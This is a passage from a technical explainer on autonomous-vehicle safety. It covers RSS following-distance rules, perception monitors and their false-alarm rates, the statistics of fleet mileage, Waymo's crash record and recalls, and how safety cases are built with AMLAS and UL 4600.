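The first three terms of the formula add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and guaranteed braking of 5 m/s², while the front car's expected braking is 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 6.9 + 0.3 + 22.2 − 12.1, or 17.3 m.

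When the gap becomes too short, the rear car has the response time to react and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. This prevents it from hitting the front car, because the gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide, and when the gap becomes unsafe, the remaining distance is just enough for the required response. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that this makes collision avoidance a mathematical theorem for cars that follow the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal verification of RSS that also covers cars approaching each other head-on.

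If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the maximum the theorem assumes, the rear car may hit it. An extremely high b_max would require a gap of about 29 m in this example, as though the front car were already standing still, and traffic would barely flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the assumed values.

The rule also applies only to objects that perception reports. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and needs 29 m to stop. A pedestrian is standing in its lane 20 m ahead, and the next vehicle is 60 m away. If perception misses the pedestrian, the software checks only the gap to the vehicle and finds it safe, so the car keeps driving. The theorem still holds, but for an object list that omits the pedestrian. A measurement error can also make an unsafe gap pass the check. If perception overestimates the front car's speed by 3 m/s, the calculated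 minimum gap falls from 17.3 m to 11.5 m.

Plausibility checks can catch some errors before they reach the rule. A program can reject a detection of a pedestrian moving at 40 m/s, or flag a lorry that vanishes in the middle of a lane. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) applies such checks to the input of RSS. The paper notes that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of its errors, and that finding missed objects requires a redundant source of sensor data. Some errors look plausible in every frame. *The missing link* (2021) describes how repeated small errors in an oncoming car's position can add up to a wrong speed estimate, so that the automated car turns left across its path.

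### Monitoring the network itself

A runtime monitor checks for signs that the network's current output is unreliable. Its detection rate is the share of bad frames that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good frames that it flags. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates.

The simplest monitors use signs of uncertainty, such as a low confidence score or disagreement between several networks. But a missed pedestrian has no confidence score, and networks with the same blind spot give the same wrong answer. Other monitors measure how far the current input is from the training data. These detect unfamiliar inputs, which the network may still get right, as Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch point out. A third kind learns which patterns of activity inside the network tend to accompany mistakes.

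*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) compared all three on a lidar detector. Of the 6,019 nuScenes frames used, 918 were counted as bad because the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 11 m wide and 50 m long ahead of the car. The paper's own monitor reduces the activity in two parts of the detector to 1,920 numbers per frame, and a small network uses these numbers from four frames to detect warning signs. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a monitor rates a random bad frame as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

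| Monitor | Ranking score | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance from training data | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Activation patterns, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Activation patterns, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

Confidence did worse than chance, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores. Even the best monitor, set to detect 95% of bad frames, would flag about 870 bad frames and 3,870 good ones. Only 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if it flagged frames at random. At a threshold that caught half of the bad frames, it still flagged 24% of the good ones. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using it alongside other evidence, not as a safety mechanism of its own. Their test covers only one detector, but it shows that such monitors are far from reliable enough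 to trigger a stop.

### False alarms per hour

Even a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would be unusable if every alarm triggered braking. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so the car would brake unnecessarily 108 times an hour. Reducing this to once in ten hours would require a monitor that wrongly flags at most about one frame in a million.

Engineers can require an alarm to persist over several frames before the vehicle acts on it. Consecutive frames are almost identical, so false alarms come in bursts, as missed detections of pedestrians do. If the 108 false alarms form 11 bursts of about ten frames each, waiting for three frames eliminates none of the bursts, whereas three false alarms in a row would occur only about once in 9,000 hours if they were independent. Waiting for 15 frames would eliminate all the bursts, but it takes half a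 second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m.

A more efficient filter keeps a running total that rises with each suspicious frame, falls with each normal one, and triggers an alarm at a set limit. Statisticians call this change-point detection. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures such filters by their worst average delay and the mean time between false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes how stricter control of false alarms slows detection.

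In the standard theory, the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so going from one false alarm a minute to one in ten hours would slightly less than double the delay. The longer delay is worthwhile if every frame adds independent evidence, but a weak monitor gains little from waiting when the frames are nearly identical. The monitors in both papers also add up errors in predicting how other road users will move, so they register no error for a pedestrian who never appears on the object list and therefore has no predicted path.

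### Can a simple monitor carry the safety requirement?

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, argue that engineers should verify a small monitor around the network instead of the network itself. They write the safety requirement as a logical formula, and a program generates the monitor's code from it. If the network violates the requirement, the monitor triggers a fallback. They propose that a monitor built to ASIL B could support a network whose function requires ASIL D.

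ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between independent components. If the requirement is rated ASIL D, the strictest grade, the two components can be rated B and B, C and A, or D and no safety grade. If the monitor were rated B, the network would also have to meet B. The monitor and the sensors it relies on would have to meet D for the network to need no safety grade.

Yang and Wang tested a pedestrian detector in CARLA, requiring it to detect any pedestrian within 30 m ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The detector failed this requirement in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, glare from low sun caused the detector to miss a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor flagged the failure because the pedestrian had been on the object list and then disappeared from it. It could not have caught the failure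 in this way if the pedestrian had stepped out during the glare, because they would not yet have been on the list.

The result of 29 out of 31 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment defined a failure as a breach of the same rule that the monitor checks. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per run. If each run lasted a minute, that would mean about two false alarms an hour.

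In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a true pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". Checking this rule requires knowing which objects are true pedestrians. A simulator provides that information, but on the road only another perception system could, and it would need the same assurance as the first. The main objection to simple monitors is therefore that recognising a perception failure can be as hard as perceiving correctly.

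The objection doesn't apply to every requirement. A monitor can determine that the car shouldn't hit an object without identifying it as a person or a statue. A simple program can group nearby lidar points and brake if anything solid stands in the car's path. Engineers can test such a program thoroughly, and it needs no training images of wheelchair users or construction workers. It will sometimes brake for steam or a plastic bag, but within the limits of its sensor it can enforce the requirement not to drive into solid objects. It can't predict whether a woman waiting at the kerb is about to step out, so the network must still anticipate people's movements.

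### Reaching a safe state

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the car has to do something safer than continue driving normally. Yang and Wang distinguish three responses. A fail-safe car moves to a minimal risk condition, for example by making a controlled stop. A fail-operational car switches to a backup, such as a second network or a simpler controller. A fail-degraded car continues with restrictions, such as a lower speed and longer gaps.

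Stopping is simple, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard. To pull over onto the hard shoulder, the car must find it, check that it is clear and steer there, all of which requires perception. A robotaxi that may have to pull over therefore needs a second channel, with its own power supply and computer, that can drive the car for a short time.

A car needs less certainty to slow down than to brake hard, because a false alarm that reduces speed gently delays the trip by a few seconds, while one that triggers full braking could cause a rear-end collision. Slowing down also shortens the stopping distance, from 28 m at 50 km/h to 13 m at 30 km/h with the one-second reaction assumed earlier. Weak monitors such as TRIM might therefore be useful if the car slows on a doubtful signal and brakes hard only when a second sensor confirms an obstacle. But a monitor that flags a quarter of good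 frames would still keep the car slow much of the time.

These measures must keep the robotaxi within the limit calculated earlier, one failure to brake in 230,000 encounters with pedestrians. Suppose its main channel fails once in 20,000 encounters. A monitor and fallback would have to prevent 91% of those failures, in time and without constant false alarms, which is far more than the monitors tested on nuScenes achieved. Adding a second channel of the same quality would meet the limit if 5% of misses had a common cause, since the rate would fall to about one in 400,000. At the correlation of 0.16 that Cao and colleagues' results imply for close objects, the rate would be about one in 125,000, which is above the limit.

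## What road mileage and recalls show about safety

The failure rates calculated so far come from recordings, simulators and assumptions about how often a car meets a pedestrian. Driving on public roads provides a more direct check, because researchers can count a fleet's crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. But deaths are so rare that even a large fleet produces little evidence about them, and many of the faults that have led to recalls caused no crash.

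### How many miles support a claim

Suppose a fleet kills r people per mile. If the deaths are independent, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To claim with confidence C that its rate is below r, a company must drive without a death until this probability falls to 1 − C, because a fleet with a rate of r would be unlikely to get that far. Solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

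*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing −ln(0.05), which is about 3.0, by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

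After one death, the company needs the probability of at most one death, e^(−rn)(1 + rn), to fall to 5%, which happens when rn is 4.74, or at about 435 million miles. After two deaths, it needs 578 million miles. The company also has to choose the distance beforehand. If it plans to stop at 275 million miles after a clean run but continue to 435 million after one death, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

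These distances support only the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers by some margin, however small. To show that they are at least twice as safe as American drivers were in 2024, a fleet would have to drive 500 million miles without a death. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

### Evidence that arrives sooner

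Less severe crashes accumulate faster. Kalra and Paddock give a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show with 95% confidence that a fleet's injury rate is lower. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate. A car that never follows too closely but fails to detect pedestrians on dark roads could injure fewer people than human drivers but kill more.

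Simulation lets researchers study crashes without waiting for them to happen on the road. *TeraSim* (2025) ran the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, through about 6,000 episodes of simulated everyday traffic. The software crashed about 2,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. The simulator gave it the exact position of every object, so the test measured only planning and could not show whether the system would miss a pedestrian. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Reconstructions of human crashes can't include crashes that only an automated car would cause.

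The mileage formula also leaves out what the company knew about the car's safety before driving began. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineering mailing list, objects that nobody would develop a car without extensive precautions, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. For example, an assessor might consider only two possibilities, that the car kills 0.2 people per 100 million miles or that it kills 2.18, twice the human rate. If earlier tests make the assessor 90% sure of the lower rate, 100 million miles without a death raise this to 98.5%. An assessor who starts at 50% reaches only 88%, so the strength of the earlier evidence still matters after 100 million miles.

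Software updates weaken the evidence from past mileage, because retraining can change a network's behaviour in any situation. Waymo's crash statistics pool all its software versions, which the company defends as normal practice in safety research and necessary for statistical power. Its cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so a version used for a month would cover about 17 million. At Waymo's average rate, that would include about 11 crashes with a reported injury. If a new version doubled the rate, the increase to 22 crashes would be noticeable, but a 20% rise would add only about two crashes and be hard to distinguish from chance.

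### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. It starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that go unreported.

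| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

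The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals allow only for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes, not for any error in the human baseline.

The pedestrian row is the strongest evidence so far that a self-driving car can protect pedestrians better than the average driver does, even though nobody can prove that its networks will detect them. It can't show how much the networks contributed, because lower speeds, extra sensors and cautious planning would also reduce the count.

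The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, compared with an expected 169, and these make up almost half of its injury crashes. It had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404.

#### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At least two people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report based on federal records, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and was hit by another car. Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but the human baseline also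 counts crashes regardless of fault.

The figure of 1.09 deaths is also the wrong baseline for a single fleet. It counts each death once, but a fatal crash often involves several vehicles, and a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. In the areas where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles outside freeways, according to figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). At that rate, they would be involved in about six over 271 million miles. With one fatal crash, Waymo would need about 215 million miles to show at 95% confidence that its rate is lower, and it has driven that far. With two, it would need about 286 million, which it had not reached by June. Whether the difference is statistically significant therefore depends on a single crash that Waymo's car probably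 could not have prevented.

### Independent checks

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. Their main problem was that automated-car companies must report far more minor crashes than human drivers do. The three researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

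Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60–75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68–89%). In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars were 91% less likely per mile to rear-end the other vehicle and 40% less likely to be rear-ended, though the latter difference could be due to chance.

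The sample was too small to show whether the cars were safer than human drivers for pedestrians and cyclists. It included one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, and the estimate for cyclists ranged from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many. The evidence of a safety benefit for these groups still comes from Waymo's larger analysis, which uses public crash reports that others can check.

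Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared how often cars hit others from behind with how often they are hit from behind. This method needs no mileage data, so it can include every company. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, human drivers are in the striking vehicle as often as in the struck one, while driverless cars were the striking vehicle only 0.12 times as often as the struck one (0.05–0.23). If being hit from behind is a fair measure of how much a car drives, driverless cars run into others much less often than human drivers do. Braking abruptly for no reason would also lower the ratio, because it gets a car hit more often, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

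### How much depends on the baseline

The San Francisco figures show how much the choice of baseline matters. Waymo estimates that human drivers there would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Applying Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure to 1.87, still far below Waymo's. The same adjustment almost exactly closes the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so the remaining difference in San Francisco probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most.

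Waymo's adjustment is reasonable because busy streets have more crashes per mile. But if the lower figure of 1.87 were right for San Francisco, the reduction there would be 64% instead of 90%, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 71% instead of 82%. Waymo would still have the lower crash rate, but the size of the difference depends on the adjustment, and the published confidence intervals do not account for uncertainty in that adjustment.

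Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so comparing Waymo with it may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, partly addresses this objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems, so the vehicle's age explains little of the difference.

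Distracted and drunk drivers are harder to remove from the baseline, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. None of these studies shows that Waymo drives as well as a competent and careful person, the benchmark in the UN rules. Teoh and colleagues say that a deployment is not safe just because its crash rate is lower than that of human drivers.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Jang compared the more serious crashes of all driverless companies with those of human drivers. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes, or 44% when the automated car was occupied, compared with 66% of the human ones. Occupancy accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not its car is occupied, and that crashes with airbag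 deployments have fallen just as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall result, but the injury figure does not measure the reduction in a passenger's own risk.

#### Who writes the crash reports

These studies rely on crash descriptions written by the companies. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and compared its answers with other fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised only seven of these from the text. When the report named a police agency, the model still judged 47% of the crashes not worth reporting to the police, nearly always because the description did not mention the police. Human readers may do better, but they can't recover facts that the company left out.

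Raw crash counts are no better as a measure of safety. Infobae gives a total of 797 reported Waymo crashes in six months, but in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Federal reporting thresholds also changed in June 2025, so counts from before and after that date aren't comparable. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and location.

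At present only Waymo publishes enough mileage for such comparisons. Its result can't be transferred to another company, which will have different sensors, networks, streets and operating rules. The IIHS study includes 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but could not calculate a comparable rate for them. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo's record includes no driving in snow or on freeways, so it can't be used to judge safety in those conditions.

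### Repeated failures of one kind

Every Waymo with the same software has the same faults, so an error that is rare in one car can happen regularly across the fleet. In an ordinary recall, only some of the vehicles may have the defective part, but regulators estimated that 100% of the vehicles affected by Waymo's flooding recall had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Phil Koopman, who earlier objected to judging safety by averages, told Infobae that summary figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

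#### School buses, December 2025

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In November 2025, NHTSA released a letter from the Austin school district listing 19 times Waymos had passed stopped buses, including one when a student was still in the road. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo said a software update that month had fixed the problem and made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, but the district counted at least five violations after an earlier assurance of a fix. Waymo filed a recall in December.

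A year later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

Crash statistics include these violations only if the car hits something. Checking Waymo's comparison with human drivers also requires knowing how many stopped buses its cars encountered, because nineteen violations would be a poor record in 200 encounters but a much better one in 20,000.

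The public accounts don't establish whether the cars failed to recognise the buses' signals or recognised them and drove on. In the case that first drew NHTSA's attention, the car stopped and then drove around the bus. That looks like a planning error, but Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position.

#### Flooded roads, May 2026

The cause of the next recall is clearer. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, NHTSA wrote in its letter acknowledging the recall that the software could recognise the water and slow down, but still allowed the car to drive in. More training images of floods would not necessarily have helped, because the perception system had detected the water and the planner gave the hazard too little weight.

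On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in heavy rain. Four days later, it began recalling 3,791 vehicles while still working on a permanent remedy. The immediate fix was a narrower ODD, which a company can put in place much faster than it can retrain and test a network.

#### Freeway construction zones, June 2026

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter freeway construction zones that were closed to traffic. NHTSA's recall documents list at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in May. It planned to make the cars detect when they were in a construction zone and avoid entering one. This suggests that recognition was at least part of the problem, though a car may detect every cone and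 still fail to infer that the lane is closed.

The cars were back on freeways by autumn, and a similar problem recurred. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a filing that lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. When Waymo filed its second freeway recall on 19 November, it had not finished a remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The 82% reduction in injury crashes comes from the published comparison, which covers only surface streets, so it does not address California's concern.

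#### Emergency scenes and poor visibility

The other recall filed that day followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The Waymo recognised an officer's signal to stop, initially gave it the right priority, and obeyed it. When crossing traffic blocked its view of the officer, the car did not keep to the instruction. It moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The Uber car in Tempe failed in a related way, when its software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

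Testing the network on photographs of officers would not find this fault, because recognition works in every photograph. A test has to hide the officer for a few seconds and check that the car stays where it is. In July, NHTSA had warned about automated vehicles at emergency scenes, where hand signals, closed lanes and unusual vehicle positions often occur together. Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November.

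In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in poor visibility, caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigators set out to examine whether the software could detect when visibility was too poor and respond properly. If a camera doesn't detect a pedestrian, changing the planner's priorities can help only if the software can detect that its view is unreliable. Full Self-Driving requires a human supervisor, so these crashes can't be compared directly with Waymo's driverless record.

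### Warning signs before a crash

To find faults before they injure someone, a company can track leading indicators. These are events that happen more often than crashes and tend to precede them, such as hard braking, passing too close to a cyclist, running a red light or detecting a pedestrian only at the last moment. The company has to define each indicator precisely. For example, it might define a near miss as any moment when the car is less than one second from hitting a pedestrian at their current speeds and directions.

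If Waymo's cars had one such near miss every 100,000 miles, they would have about 170 in a month of 17 million miles. A 20% increase would bring the total to 204, which would happen by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred, whereas the same increase in injury crashes would go unnoticed.

An indicator is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm it is meant to predict. If an update makes a car brake harder but earlier, hard braking may increase while collisions with pedestrians fall. The company can check whether the cities and software versions with more near misses later have more injury crashes. It should also divide the number of near misses by the number of encounters, since a fleet that moves from quiet suburbs to a city centre will have more near misses even if its software is unchanged.

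A more serious limitation of the car's own records is that the software records no near miss with a pedestrian it never detects, however close the car came. To find these cases, engineers can run a slower and more accurate detector over the stored sensor data, or use later frames in which the person is easier to see. Outside reports can also help, as in Austin, where the school district counted the illegal passes, including at least one that a camera had recorded.

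A collision can also show how well the car avoided a worse one. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before impact, which would have removed nearly 90% of its kinetic energy. The company says that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. That comparison starts when the child appeared, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly because the school was nearby and the SUV blocked the view. Two federal agencies are investigating the crash.

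### Turning a failure into a test

After a failure in service, engineers save the sensor data, the software version and a record of the car's decisions. They then replay the event to find out whether the error was in perception, prediction or planning. In a failure involving a school bus, they would check whether the car detected the bus, its lights and its stop arm, and whether it applied the stopping rule to its own lane.

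Next, engineers vary the event. The bus can approach from the side or stand beyond the top of a hill, a van can hide its stop arm, and a child can cross early or late. Engineers also search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes that ended without a violation, because the car may have avoided one only by luck. They add some of the new scenes to the training data and keep others for testing, preferably from different streets and with different buses.

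A period without violations after the update is weak evidence that it worked. If a car illegally passes one stopped bus in 50 and the update changes nothing, the car still has a 13% chance of committing no violations in its next 100 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 encounters with no violations. Some of these can take place in simulation or on a closed course, but the result then depends on how closely the simulated or staged buses resemble real ones.

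#### Checking what else the update changed

Engineers should run the old and new versions on the same large set of scenes and compare the results scene by scene. Suppose the old version handles 9,800 of 10,000 scenes correctly and the new one handles 9,830. The total rose by 30, but the update may have fixed 130 scenes and broken 100 others. If most of the newly broken scenes involve children, the company should reject the update despite its better score. It should also reject any version that fails certain scenes, including those that reproduce any past cause of a recall.

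Other road users in a recording can't react to the new version's decisions, so replaying recordings isn't enough to test an update. A car that stops more readily for school buses may also stop for parked buses with their lights off, and the driver behind may run into it. Waymo's cars are already hit from behind in many of their injury crashes, so any update that causes more braking needs a simulation in which following traffic responds realistically, and a separate count of unnecessary stops.

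The next step is to run the new version in cars without letting it control them, and examine the moments when its decisions differ from the current version's. After that, the company can release it to a small part of the fleet. If a tenth of Waymo's cars used a new version for a week, they would drive about 400,000 miles and have roughly 0.3 injury crashes at the usual rate. Even a version four times as dangerous would be expected to have only about one. A week without an injury crash would therefore be little evidence that the new version is safe. To decide whether to expand the release, the company has to use more frequent events, such as hard braking and traffic violations, and compare them with the older version's on the same streets in the same week.

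Waymo says it evaluates every new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria before release. Its cars continued to commit school-bus violations after its update, which suggests that those criteria, or the scenes used to check them, were inadequate for at least one well-known rule. A company that has announced a fix should publish how many stopped buses its cars encountered before and after it, and how many they passed illegally, so that a regulator doesn't have to wait a year to learn whether the update worked.

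## Assembling the safety case and obtaining approval

A regulator usually has to decide whether a robotaxi may carry passengers before its fleet has driven far enough to produce such figures. The company therefore submits a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering firm that proposed an approval process for low-speed automated vehicles, lists four kinds of evidence: a description of the vehicles and their operation, safety analysis, test results, and proof that the company manages safety properly. The argument explains why this evidence is complete enough to support the claim. Without the argument, an assessor would have to guess what the company had concluded from thousands of test results.

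### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

The robotaxi in the earlier calculations may fail to brake for at most one in 230,000 of the pedestrians it encounters. Its engineers reserve almost a quarter of that allowance for failures of the planner and the brakes. The claim for detection is therefore that, while driving in its ODD, the car fails to detect a pedestrian in time to brake in no more than one encounter in 300,000.

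The context of the claim defines its terms. The ODD is still city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h and no snow. "In time" means at least 28 m away, the car's stopping distance at 50 km/h. An encounter is an occasion when the car has to brake for somebody. If the company also counted people walking along the pavement, it might record 100 times as many encounters and could meet the same limit even if the car failed to detect up to 100 times as many people in its path. The context also includes the exact software version.

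The argument depends on the robotaxi's two perception channels, one using cameras and the other using lidar and radar. If each channel misses at most one pedestrian in 20,000, and no more than 5% of those misses are shared with the other channel, both will miss the same pedestrian in at most one case in 400,000, which is within the limit. The table breaks this argument into sub-claims, with illustrative evidence for each.

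| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The camera channel misses at most 1 pedestrian in 20,000 | 60,000 recorded encounters without a miss | People who labelled the recordings may have overlooked the same dark figures as the network |
| The lidar and radar channel misses at most 1 in 20,000 | The same 60,000 encounters | The recordings come from one city |
| The channels share at most 5% of their misses | Track tests in heavy rain and behind parked vans | There are too few misses to measure the share |
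| No listed group does worse | Separate results for children, wheelchair users and construction workers | Some groups are rare in the data, and others are not on the list |
| The car stops driving when snow begins | Track tests with artificial snow | Real snow may start too gradually for the car to notice |

The claim depends most on the 5% figure for misses shared by both channels. It fails if they share more than 6.7%, and the nuScenes results of Cao and colleagues imply about 16% for close objects. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 5%, engineers would have to examine 59 misses by one channel and find that the other channel caught every one. At one miss per 20,000 encounters, collecting 59 would take about 1.2 million encounters. Testing both channels together against the limit of one in 300,000 would take 900,000 encounters, which still means 900 million miles of driving.

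There is also little evidence on particular groups. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, the 60,000 encounters include 600 wheelchair users. Detecting all 600 shows only that the channel misses fewer than one in 200 of them.

The company should record the 5% in the safety case as a judgement and limit the harm if it is wrong. It could start with 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, which together would have about 5,000 encounters a year. Even if the channels share 16% of their misses and a car fails once in 125,000 encounters, the expected number of failures would be 0.04 a year. The approval could then require further evidence before the fleet grows.

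### AMLAS, UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0

Several published methods help engineers build such a case. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York method that the SMIRK team followed. It divides the network's part of the case into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template argument that engineers fill in with their own records. At the data stage, for example, the robotaxi company would have to explain why its images represent rainy nights in the ODD, and at the verification stage it would use images that the developers had not seen. AMLAS starts from a safety requirement that the vehicle's designers have already assigned to the network, so engineers cannot use it to show that one miss in 20,000 is the right limit. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a lifecycle similar to the AMLAS stages.

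UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Philip Koopman as its main author, covers the whole vehicle and its life on the road, including maintenance and the people around the car. Much of it is long lists of hazards, pitfalls and design issues. The company must address each mandatory item or explain why it does not apply, which makes it harder to overlook an awkward subject. The standard also requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company.

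UL 4600 sets no pass mark, but it requires safety performance indicators, measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case has become false. The robotaxi company could count how often the lidar channel finds a pedestrian whom the cameras missed. If the cars encounter a pedestrian every 1,000 miles and the cameras miss one in 20,000, a fleet driving 17 million miles a month, like Waymo's, should record about 0.85 such misses a month. At that rate, five or more misses would occur in fewer than one month in 500, so five in a month would be a strong reason to reopen the case. The count would leave out any pedestrian whom both channels missed.

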